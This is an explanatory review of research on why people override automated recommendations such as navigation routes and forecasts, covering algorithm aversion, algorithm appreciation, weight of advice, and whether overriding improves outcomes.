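# Overriding automated recommendations: why people do it, when they beat the algorithm, and how they feel afterwards

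## What it means to override an automated recommendation and to beat it

Computers now supply drivers with routes, shop managers with prices and judges with risk scores. In most of these settings a person still makes the final choice, and often rejects the computer's recommendation. Researchers in psychology, economics and engineering study why people do this, how often it leads to a better result, and how they feel about it afterwards. These researchers use "algorithm" loosely to mean any automated system that gives a prediction or a recommendation, from a two-variable formula to a chatbot.

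Take a driver on her way home from work. Her navigation app shows a route along the ring road with an estimated time of 35 minutes. She turns off through the villages instead and gets home in 32. Her turn is an override: a decision that departs from what the system recommended, or from what it would have done by default. (A shop manager who changes a price that the software was about to post overrides it in the same sense.)

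Beating the algorithm means getting a better outcome by overriding its recommendation than by following it. The driver beat the algorithm's estimate, but to tell whether she beat the algorithm, we would have to compare her 32 minutes with the time the ring road would have taken that evening. That time is the counterfactual outcome, what would have happened under the option she did not take. If the ring road cleared and the drive would have taken 28 minutes, she lost four minutes while believing she had gained three. She may never find out, because she cannot drive both roads at once.

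Her reason for turning off matters too. If a colleague had texted her that the police were about to close a lane, and the app's data did not yet include the closure, she had private information, which is something relevant that the person knows and the system does not. But if she reacted to a queue ahead that the app had already included in its 35 minutes, she had no new information and was correcting for the same delay a second time. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) describes this mistake, called double counting, among managers who adjust sales forecasts.

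All of this assumes that she wants to get home quickly. If she hates the ring road, 40 minutes through the villages may suit her better than 28 on the motorway, and the app's measure, travel time, is then the wrong one for judging her choice.

### Counting gains and losses

A single drive is weak evidence of whether overriding was a good decision, because a bad decision can turn out well by luck. Over many decisions, we can compare how many errors the user corrects with how many she introduces. Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a user overrides 20 of its answers. The machine was wrong on 8 of those 20, so she corrects 8 errors. It was right on the other 12, so she makes those answers wrong. The number of correct answers falls from 80 to 80 + 8 − 12 = 76.

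In general, if a user overrides n answers and the machine was wrong in a share q of them, the number of right answers changes by n(2q − 1). Overriding therefore helps only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. Here q was 0.4, so overriding reduced the number of right answers.

This user has some skill at spotting the machine's errors. The machine errs in 20% of all cases and in 40% of the cases she picked, so she finds its errors at twice the rate of chance. If she had picked her 20 cases at random, she could have expected to correct 4 answers and spoil 16, which would leave 68 right. Her judgement gets her 8 more right answers than that, but still 4 fewer than if she had left the machine alone. A more accurate machine is harder to beat, so against one that is right 95 times in 100, she would have to find errors at more than ten times the rate of chance to come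 out ahead.

The one-half rule assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the question has only two possible answers. The first assumption is often false. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as ordering a needless biopsy, a doctor who overrides a machine's "no tumour" result does more good than harm on average when the machine is wrong in more than one in ten of those cases. The second assumption matters because, with more than two options, a person can be right that the machine is wrong and still do no better. For example, a driver with five possible routes can reject a bad one and choose a worse one.

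### Measuring how far people follow advice

Many recommendations are numbers, and people can go part of the way towards a number. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the usual way of studying this to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. For answers that come in categories, experimenters count how often people switch from their first answer to the advised one. For numbers they compute the weight of advice, the distance a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

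weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a baker expects to sell 100 loaves tomorrow, the software's forecast is 140, and she settles on 110. Her weight of advice is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. Calculating the weight requires an estimate made before the advice arrives. Experimenters can require one, but few people outside a laboratory write one down.

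Weight of advice does not depend on the correct answer. If the baker sells 120 loaves, her final figure was off by 10 and the software's by 20, so she beat it. If she sells 140, she was off by 30 and the software was exact. Her weight of advice is 0.25 in both cases. A low weight alone therefore does not establish algorithm aversion, which means relying on an algorithm less than on a human or oneself even though the algorithm performs at least as well. The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, is easier to detect because it means giving the same advice more weight when it is believed to come from an algorithm rather than a person.

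Researchers need to know the correct answer to judge whether people rely on a system well. Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure both, and describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The user in the 100-case example scored 76 because she rejected 12 correct answers and accepted 12 of the machine's 20 errors. Telling her to trust the machine more would prevent some of the wrong rejections, but might also lead her to accept some of the 8 errors she caught.

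*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possibilities when a person has answered first and the advice then contradicts her:

| First answer | Advice | She keeps her answer | She switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Correct AI reliance |

Scoring each row separately reveals who follows a blanket policy, because someone who always switches to the advice gets a perfect score when it is right and zero when it is wrong.

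These definitions rely partly on hindsight. A person who follows a machine that is right 95 times in 100 will "over-rely" in the other five cases, even if nobody could have identified those cases beforehand. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead uses a definition based on performance, under which people over-rely when they trust an AI that does worse than a person would, and under-rely when they fail to use one that does better, as when a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. This seems fairer to the user, but the case-by-case definition is easier to score, and it is the one to assume when a study doesn't say which it uses.

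### From Meehl to appropriate reliance

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* made the comparison between human and formula central to applied psychology. A prediction is "clinical" when an expert weighs the facts in her head and "statistical" when an equation or a table combines them. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors and an equation both predicted the grades of incoming students. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus other test scores, an eight-page form completed by the student, and an interview. Their predictions were roughly as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

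Meehl found about 20 such comparisons. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) report that the statistical method was equal or superior in every one, after they corrected a study that Meehl had first scored in the clinicians' favour. They also reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinicians were in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant roughly 60% correct against 50%. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, which makes the result harder to dismiss. The 8 exceptions had no obvious common feature, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to a combination of chance and the clinicians' extra information.

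This is strong evidence about experts working alone, but weaker evidence about overriding, because a person who can override sees the recommendation and departs from it only in cases she chooses. Someone who would do worse than the formula across 100 cases can still improve on it in the three where she has information the formula lacks. Meehl himself gave the standard example. A statistical model predicts whether a person will go to the cinema, and an observer happens to know that the person has just broken a leg. However accurate the model is on average, the observer should overrule it. Researchers still call such facts "broken-leg cues". In the accounting above, q is close to 1 in these cases. Problems arise when people believe they have such a cue in many cases where they don't.

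Engineers studied the subject in cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field the terms misuse, for over-reliance on automation, and disuse, for neglecting or underusing it. They attributed much disuse to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who forget how rare the danger is. If one flight in 1,000 has a certain fault, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off on 1% of healthy flights, then about ten alarms in eleven are false, and a pilot who ignores the alarm will usually be right. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when managers and designers automate a task without considering how this affects the performance of the people who work with the machine.

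Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, address both failures with a single aim, appropriate reliance. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In Wisniewski and colleagues' example of a navigation system, trust is the attitude that the system will probably get you there on time, and the willingness to follow its route comes from that attitude. But a driver may trust her app and still leave it off because typing in the address isn't worth the effort.

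Trust calibration is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how well it performs on the case at hand. Too much trust can lead to misuse of the system, and too little to disuse. Lee and See add two refinements that matter for overriding. Resolution is how much a user's trust changes with the system's capability. It is poor if a driver trusts her app almost as much in a snowstorm as on a quiet Tuesday, although its estimates are far worse in the snow. She may then override it on the wrong days, even if her level of trust is right on average. Specificity is whether she trusts the app's functions separately, for instance the map but not the arrival times.

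### Three explanations of overriding

People may override because they misjudge the machine or themselves, because they have private information, or because they value deciding for themselves. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe mechanisms relevant to all three reasons. They also point out that writers use "algorithm aversion" even when nobody knows whether the algorithm is better, or when people outperform it. The preference for humans looks like a mistake only when the algorithm does better, and even then there may be a good reason to prefer a person in a particular case.

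Several of the mechanisms Sunstein and Gaffe describe are errors of judgement. People do not understand why algorithms perform well. They forgive a human mistake more readily than the same mistake by an algorithm, a pattern that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made famous with experiments in 2015. They also resist advice that contradicts their habits. Ride-hailing drivers, for example, were less likely to follow recommendations about where to go when these clashed with their own experience or with where other drivers had gathered. This is not clear evidence of an error, because the algorithm was meant to make the best use of the whole fleet, not to raise any one driver's income, and drivers had reason to suspect that it put the company's interests before theirs. Sunstein and Gaffe concede the point about the algorithm's purpose but still think that many drivers would have earned more by complying,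 and they may be right.

Some people believe that certain experts have private information, meaning knowledge an algorithm lacks. This belief sometimes looks sound, as when long-serving IT support staff rejected an algorithm's recommendations because they foresaw damage elsewhere in the company's systems. Feddersen cites a study of five companies in which managers' forecasts explained, on average, a quarter of the variation that the statistical model had left unexplained. The managers could hardly have done this without knowing something the model did not. But experts also have a motive to believe they have special knowledge, since it is unpleasant to admit after twenty years of practice that a formula does better. They are equally confident whether or not they have such knowledge, so an observer can't use their confidence to judge whether they do.

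The value of deciding covers several motives. Some people think choice is worthwhile in itself. Others want to own the result, good or bad, or to learn by making mistakes. Sunstein and Gaffe mention travellers who enjoy planning a holiday and drivers who like finding their own way even if it takes a few minutes longer, though they doubt that many drivers are like this. They also describe people who find choosing stressful and are glad to hand it over. Moral qualms about letting an algorithm decide on bail or asylum are related, but they concern who ought to decide, and someone can have them about a case she has no part in. At work the motives are more mundane. Feddersen notes that managers adjust forecasts partly to show that they have looked at them and partly to keep in practice in case the system fails.

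We could tell the explanations apart by giving the driver a log of the true times on both roads for every evening of the past year. If she has been making an error, the log will show that going through the villages was slower on average, and she should want to stop. If she has been using private information, it will show that her route was faster on the evenings when she had a reason to turn off. If she values making the decision herself, she will keep driving through the villages even if the log shows that she loses ten minutes a week by doing so.

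## What users say about why they depart from the machine

To learn why drivers leave the route their app suggests, researchers ask them. The answers are better evidence about drivers' reasons than about whether leaving the route was a good idea, because ordinary drivers don't have a long record of how much time each route actually takes. Navigation suits this research because people often override their apps, and a phone can record both the suggested route and the one taken.

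### Seventeen drivers and 153 deviations

Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, combined interviews with recordings of trips. They recruited 17 non-professional drivers by word of mouth and through social networks. Twelve drove in the Philippines, four in Japan and one in North America. A dashboard camera filmed the road and the driver while the phone recorded its own screen. The researchers mapped each trip against the app's first recommended route and marked every point where the driver left it. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, they played each driver clips of these moments and asked what had happened. The clips help drivers remember, but may also lead them to give reasons they didn't have at the time.

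The drivers recorded 65 trips, 31 of them commutes and 34 to places they rarely or never visited. They set out on the recommended route on 37 trips and on their own usual route on 28. They chose the recommendation for its early arrival time on only about a fifth of those 37 trips. Familiarity with the roads played a part in 86% of the choices. Drivers mostly followed the app when they were running late, or when they were going somewhere completely new and so couldn't judge the route themselves. One driver would take an unfamiliar route to save ten minutes, but not to save two to five.

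Some users left a navigation app running without intending to follow its directions. One woman drove her usual way to work and used Waze only for traffic news, such as the jams and accidents its users report. Surveys of how many people use navigation therefore overstate how many follow it. AutoScout24 (2026), an online car marketplace, found that a third of 500 Austrians used navigation on most trips, but some of them may not have intended to follow the directions either.

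Samson and Sumi counted 153 deviations on 53 of the 65 trips. Some were not really overrides. On 25 trips the only deviation came near the start or the end, mostly because the driver was leaving a parking space or looking for one. Other deviations were missed turns. One driver was following the app's instruction to turn right in 100 metres, but found four corners close together and picked the wrong one.

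Drivers had several reasons for deviating deliberately. Many disliked unfamiliar roads and went back to their usual ones even when the app predicted a later arrival. Samson and Sumi compare this to the Einstellung effect, in which people stick with a solution they know although a better one is available. The comparison implies an error of judgement, but some of these drivers knowingly accepted the delay because they felt more at ease on familiar roads, which is a preference.

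Drivers also left the route because the app lacked local context. It sent them into gated communities that did not admit them and down blocked roads. Cities in the Philippines ban certain vehicles from the roads at certain hours, and the rules differ by city. One participant recalled an Uber driver who hesitated to follow Waze across a city boundary because he did not know whether his car was allowed on the other side.

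The study's best example of useful local knowledge comes from a software engineer in Manila. Waze showed heavy traffic on part of his regular route and offered him a detour almost twice as long, with an estimated time of 19 minutes, which would save him only about two minutes. He took the regular route, found it flowing freely, and arrived in about 15. Samson and Sumi suspect that the app had mistaken cars waiting at a slow traffic light for a jam. He probably did beat the algorithm, unless the detour would also have taken much less time than predicted.

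Other roads were passable but didn't suit the driver, who could reject them without doubting the app's travel times. A Japanese professor refused a shortcut through a narrow, dark street, saying it was a good route for people who knew it. A student in a rental car avoided a back street because he feared an accident. Several participants, most of them women, avoided badly lit roads in the evening.

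Bad experiences had a lasting effect. One data scientist always checked whether the suggested route included a particular small street, because Waze had sent him there many times and he had got stuck. He may have learned soundly from repeated failures, or his sample may be biased, since he remembers the evenings when he got stuck and has stopped collecting evidence about the others.

The study's percentages are less useful than its cases. Samson and Sumi put 94% of deviations under "practicality and sensibility", but this category is too broad to explain much, since it covers tolls, long detours, winding roads and easy U-turns. They put 34% under awareness of conditions on the road and 27% under the suitability of the road, and about half of the deviations had more than one reason. They put 1.3% under past experience, although they also discuss unfamiliar roads there and elsewhere attribute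 12.4% of deviations to unfamiliarity alone.

One participant overrode the app partly to maintain her navigation skills. She tried not to follow it when she knew the way, because she had come to feel "incapacitated" without it. She was willing to spend extra time on this, so a drive that took five minutes longer would not show that she had made a mistake.

Trips with at least one deviation took an average of 3.11 minutes longer than the app's estimate for its own route. Much of that excess came from a few trips. The eight with the most deviations ran over by 14.6 minutes on average and account for about 70% of the total, while trips with a single deviation ran over by an average of only 0.13 minutes. With so much variation among 53 trips, the true average could easily be zero. The comparison also relies on the app's estimate, not the time its route would actually have taken. If the estimates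 were too optimistic that day, drivers who followed the app would have been late as well, and a bad jam could make a driver both turn off repeatedly and arrive late. It is harder to explain away the finding that no driver perceived the trip as longer, even on the eight trips that ran about a quarter of an hour over.

### Why 84% success is not a measure of minutes saved

Drivers are just as confident in a 2026 survey by the RAC, a British motoring company. Of the 1,601 UK drivers surveyed, 91% used a sat-nav. According to TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS*, 89% of these users sometimes ignored the directions, and only 12% followed them without question. Of those who ignored the directions, 84% said doing so had helped.

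The 84% is a share of drivers, not of overrides. If every driver had ignored her sat-nav five times, and each attempt had a 30% chance of saving time, the chance that all five failed would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. About 83% of the drivers could then truthfully say that ignoring the sat-nav had saved them time, even though 70% of the overrides had failed. The real success rate may be much higher than 30%, but the 84% figure doesn't show that it is.

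Drivers also cannot check whether their answers are right, because they drove only one of the two roads. Moving while others queue feels like progress, and a detour that lost three minutes is easy to forget.

The survey is good evidence about what drivers believe and what annoys them. Bodyshop Magazine's *Sat-navs raise risk of head-on collision for 10% of drivers* reports that 52% complained that the sat-nav missed traffic jams and 44% that it sent them down narrow roads. Some 19% had ended up in dead ends that were hard to reverse out of, and 11% said it had directed them the wrong way along a one-way street. These figures count drivers, not trips, so they show how many people report having had bad directions but give little indication of how often directions are bad. A single bad experience may be enough to make a driver trust her own judgement for years.

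Sampling is probably a smaller problem than the question itself. The RAC's *Drivers say 'road ahead closed' signs are 'uninformative'* describes a different survey, from August 2025, in which the company weighted its 1,672 respondents to represent the British driving population. It also mentions that sat-navs sometimes miss emergency closures, so a driver who reads the road signs can have information the sat-nav lacks. The RAC does have a commercial interest in the subject, since its spokesperson used the 2026 results to recommend the company's own route planner.

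Drivers were already overriding their sat-navs by 2011. In a survey by the insurance retailer Swinton, 83% of British men and just under three-quarters of women said they regularly ignored them (Sowetan, 2011). The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend, but drivers still override their sat-navs after fifteen years of improvements in maps and live traffic data.

Some advice to override sat-navs is about safety rather than saving time. Lancefield's *Drivers told to consider ignoring sat nav directions* reports that the road safety charity IAM RoadSmart asked drivers in June 2026 to think twice before accepting diversions onto rural roads. These roads carried 45% of British traffic in 2024 but had 60% of the road deaths, or about 1.8 times as many deaths as other roads for the same amount of traffic. Road Safety GB's *Congestion and sat-navs diverting drivers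 onto higher-risk roads* (2026) reports that 42% of drivers in the charity's survey said a sat-nav had moved them onto country lanes mid-journey. A driver who stays in the motorway queue may arrive ten minutes later and still have made the better choice.

### What navigation logs add

Logs record what users did, so they don't rely on users' memories. *The Analysis of Drivers' Compliance Rate in Car Navigation Systems* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2010) compared the routes a Korean navigation service suggested with the ones people drove, using about 26,000 route requests from the Seoul area on two days in December 2009. Compliance was 68% in weekday rush hours, 73% at other times on weekdays and 69% at the weekend.

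These numbers fit the British survey better than they first appear to. A driver who follows the suggested route on 70% of her trips has less than a 3% chance of following it on ten trips in a row. Almost every driver will therefore say she sometimes ignores the directions, even though drivers follow them on most trips.

Lee and colleagues found that drivers complied less on longer trips. In the weekday rush hour, compliance was 76% on trips of up to 10 kilometres and 65% on longer ones. Earlier research had suggested that people deviate more on short trips, because they know the area. The researchers think that commuters from the satellite cities had strong views about which main road to join and which bridge to take over the Han River. A simpler explanation is that a longer trip has more junctions at which to deviate. A driver with a 2% chance of leaving the route at each junction would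 follow it to the end on 82% of trips with ten junctions and 67% of trips with twenty. This can't fully explain the difference, since compliance was no lower on trips of over 30 kilometres than on those of 10 to 30.

On weekdays, drivers deviated from the recommended route most often near the start, presumably because they knew the streets there. At weekends they deviated most often near the destination because they were confused, and the GPS traces showed them missing motorway exits or driving to the wrong place. A compliance rate does not distinguish between these two reasons for leaving the route.

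The drivers' routes were on average 8% longer than the suggested ones on weekdays and 4% longer at weekends. The study did not measure travel time, so the longer routes may have been faster. An article in The Conversation reports another study, which used GPS data to look at travel time. It found that about half of drivers' favourite routes were not the ones a navigation device would have recommended, and that only a third of all the routes people took minimised travel time. This is a reason to doubt that habit leads drivers to the fastest road. It is weaker evidence about overrides, because many of the drivers may not have had a recommendation to reject, and drivers who do reject one can choose when to do so.

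### Folk theories

A self-employed 58-year-old driver in Samson and Sumi's study usually took his regular route and left Waze running because he believed the app would learn it. After some months, Waze still did not offer that route first. Samson and Sumi explain that such apps learn routes to recommend to everyone, not to one person. His belief was a folk theory, a user's informal idea of how a system works, which can affect what the user does even if it is inaccurate.

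Folk theories became a research subject largely through social media. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, review work on Facebook, where most users once did not know that an algorithm left out some of their friends' posts. Some were angry when researchers showed them what was missing. Later studies found that many users had formed theories about how the feed chose its posts, and that some made concrete plans based on them. A wrong theory can survive for a long time if acting on it feels effective. In one experiment that Springer and Whittaker cite, people who received controls that did nothing were more satisfied with their news feed.

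Springer and Whittaker's experiments suggest how a folk theory can lead someone to reject a machine's answer. They built a meter that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was. One version showed only the overall rating. Another also coloured each word to show how it had affected the rating, which revealed almost everything the program did. The colours helped people who had no idea how the meter worked, but people who already had a theory tended to fixate on the words it had misjudged and lost confidence in it. Both versions were equally accurate, so these users changed their opinion because what they saw didn't match their theory. A driver who thinks she knows how her app chooses roads may react the same way to a strange-looking turn.

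At work, people have more reason to get their theories right. *Algorithmic Management and Algorithmic Competencies* studies freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace whose algorithms help to assign work and evaluate workers. The freelancers pieced together how its automated features worked, and some used this knowledge to bypass or manipulate the algorithms. *"Making Out" While Driving* (Cameron, 2022) describes how ride-hailing drivers make games of their work. A freelancer who changes her behavior so that the platform will rank her higher is trying to change what the system does next, rather than rejecting a particular recommendation.

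### Steering what the system recommends next

People may override a recommendation to get a better result, to influence what the system recommends later, or both. For example, a driver who takes his usual route with Waze running might want to get home and also to get a better suggestion next month. Comparing only travel times would miss the second aim.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, use a simple model to distinguish naive users from strategic ones. A naive user picks the response, such as watching a video to the end, that gets her the most from the current item. A strategic user considers how her response will affect later recommendations, and maximises her expected total benefit over all of them.

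Suppose a cat video is worth 3 to a user now and skipping it is worth 0. She believes that if she watches it, her next ten videos will all be about cats and worth 1 each, and that if she skips it, she will get a mixture worth 2 each. By her estimate, watching gives her 3 + 10 = 13 and skipping gives her 20, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. A company that interprets the skip as dislike will be wrong. Her choice depends only on what she believes about the algorithm, so she would skip the video even if her belief were false.

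To test whether people do this, Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would pay more attention to "likes" and "dislikes", told another that it would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song, and gave a control group no such information. The player chose every song at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music. The group told about likes used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the group told about listening time.

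On its own, this could just mean that people press a button more after someone mentions it. To check, the experiment led half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end and the other half to think the researchers were studying the general public's tastes. The two groups behaved differently on almost every measure, which makes it more likely that people who expected recommendations were trying to influence them, and not just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

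In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they tried to steer their recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored songs or videos they liked because they feared getting too many similar ones. Others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. The survey question may have encouraged such answers, because it asked whether people ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it and then gave examples. The experiment is stronger evidence that people try to steer, but it doesn't show whether steering works, because the songs were random and clicking could not improve them during the sessions.

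## Experiments on how much weight people give algorithms

To test whether people treat algorithms differently from other advisers, researchers run experiments in which they know how accurate the advice is and control what people see or believe about its source. Researchers can't learn this from interviews and driving logs, because a driver who stops trusting her app after it sends her into a jam might also stop trusting a friend who gave the same bad directions.

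### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) starts with the example of a driver who leaves her usual road to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes late. She will probably shrug it off, but if her GPS had made the same mistake, she might be reluctant to use the GPS again.

In the first of five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They read application data on real MBA students, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank in the class. The ranks were based on a measure of success that combined grades, the respect of classmates and later career. A statistical model used the same data to predict the ranks, so participants had no information that the model lacked.

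The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first group predicted the results of 15 students and learned the true result after each prediction. The second made no predictions but saw the model's predictions and the true results. The third saw both their own predictions and the model's, and the fourth skipped this stage. The next stage involved ten new students and paid participants $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the true result. Before it began, participants chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for all ten.

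People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen their own predictions. Across the five experiments, the model had a smaller average error than the person for 610 of the 741 people who saw both. In three of the four experiments that allow the comparison, these people still chose the model clearly less often than people who had never seen its predictions. In the fourth, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

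Two further experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people recruited online, used a task in which the model had a bigger advantage. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model at work still made people less likely to choose it, but the effect was much smaller than in the MBA experiment. In the larger airline experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it at work bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

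Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5:

| Experiment | Confidence in | Saw neither | Saw own forecasts | Saw the model's | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | The model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| MBA students | Oneself | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Air passengers (larger) | The model | 3.75 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| Air passengers (larger) | Oneself | 2.92 | 2.78 | 2.83 | 2.90 |

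These ratings are the main evidence that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person after seeing either make a mistake. In the MBA experiment, people's confidence in the model fell by about half a point after they saw its errors. Seeing their own errors lowered their confidence in themselves by less than a quarter of a point, a drop that could be due to chance, even though their errors were larger on average (about 27 percentiles, against 23 for the model).

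Watching the model lowered people's confidence in it, but made their expectations more realistic. In the MBA experiment, people who had seen neither forecaster expected 47% of the model's predictions to fall within 5 percentiles of the truth, while those who had watched only the model expected 28%. The true figure was about 18%, since the model would have earned an average of $1.78 from ten predictions that each paid $1 if they came that close. People remained too optimistic about themselves. Those who had seen both forecasters expected 32% of their own predictions to come that close, when the true figure was about 14%. They expected 37% of the model's to do so, so they rated it as more accurate than themselves. They gave these estimates after choosing between the two, which makes it harder to explain the choice as a simple misjudgement of which was more accurate.

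Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people avoided the model because they wanted to make the predictions themselves. Choosing the model would have earned the average participant only 40 cents more, and some people might gladly give that up to rely on their own judgement. In this version, 354 new participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part earlier. Seeing the model's errors still put people off it, which pride in their own forecasts can't explain. Pride may add to the effect, though, since people bet on the model more often against a stranger than against themselves.

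Participants also believed that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that were true, it would be reasonable to forgive a person's past errors. But it was false in this task, where people's average error was about 27 percentiles in both the practice and paid rounds.

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* gives a more charitable explanation for such choices. In its experiments, participants learned the size of an earlier error by an AI, a human forecaster or both. They turned away from the AI when its error was larger than they would have expected from a person, but not when the human forecaster had made the same error. This could explain the choices of the group in the MBA experiment who saw only the model's predictions, because they had seen the model's errors but not the person's. It is a weaker explanation for the group who saw both sets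 of predictions, since most of them had watched the person do worse.

### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked how people treat an algorithm's advice before they have seen it succeed or fail. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, but half read that it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

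| Task | Participants | Weight of advice "from people" | Weight of advice "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how attractive and enjoyable one stranger would find another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

In the first task, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164. Someone who first guessed 143 would have moved to 149 if she gave the advice the average weight given to advice from people, and to 152 if she gave it the average weight given to advice from an algorithm. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combines 129 datasets, puts the average weight at 32% for advisers who sound low in quality, 37% for neutral ones and 48% for those who sound good. Calling the source an algorithm may have worked much like calling it a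 good adviser.

Logg and her co-authors showed 119 researchers the materials from the attraction task and asked them to predict the outcome. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the human advice more weight.

People can show algorithm appreciation, giving an algorithm more weight than a person, and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, 671 people received either the guess of one random person or an algorithm's average of 314 guesses. The average was so much more reliable than a single guess that the best policy was to adopt it almost completely, but people gave it a weight of only 0.34. They gave the single person's guess a weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been best.

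People were less likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues reused the air-passenger task with 403 people, none of whom had seen any forecasts. When choosing between the algorithm and another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. The two groups were equally confident in the algorithm, but people trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger. The 66% is more relevant to overriding, because people who override usually prefer their own judgement to the algorithm's.

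The last experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the chances of three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their final forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

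The experts' apparent loss of accuracy from overriding advice was measured on only three events. For one of them, the advice gave a 12% probability that a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016. This happened, so ignoring the advice was right that time. The evidence that experts discount all advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that doing so makes them less accurate. In *Advice taking in medical decision making*, Kostopoulou (2026) attributes clinicians' frequent preference for their own judgement over statistical algorithms to the same general tendency to discount advice. On this account, doctors who ignore a risk score may well ignore a colleague's advice too.

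### How both results can hold

The two sets of experiments mostly agree where they overlap. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split. Logg and her co-authors tested only such people. They point out that later writers often cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, although its finding was about how people respond after seeing an algorithm err.

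How much people favour humans over AI also depends on whether the human is an expert. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 comparisons of how people respond to AI and to humans, with 76,142 participants in all. They measured each difference as d, the gap between the two average responses divided by the typical spread of responses. The overall average was −0.21, where a negative value means that people favoured the human. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 56% of the time. Their detailed results, in *Descriptive Statistics*, give an average of −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 otherwise, so part of the apparent aversion to algorithms is respect for experts.

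The type of task may also matter. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argued in 2019 that people accept algorithms more readily for objective tasks than for subjective ones. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) cites their work among the studies that qualify both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. The idea is plausible, but the combined evidence for it is weak. Zehnle and her co-authors found averages of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

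"Subjective" may cover different kinds of judgment. Logg's participants gave more weight to the algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction, but they were predicting someone else's feelings, and a researcher could in principle check the answer by asking that person. When someone chooses a film for herself, her own taste is the standard. Earlier studies that Logg and her co-authors review found that people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, possibly because the friends knew them better.

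*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies and sorts them by whether people think the AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. People favoured AI when they thought it more capable and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27), and favoured humans in all other cases (d = −0.50). This accounts for the appreciation in Logg's estimation tasks and for people's reluctance to let a machine judge what is special about them. It also fits the private-information explanation, since someone who thinks her case is unusual may believe that the system lacks facts about it.

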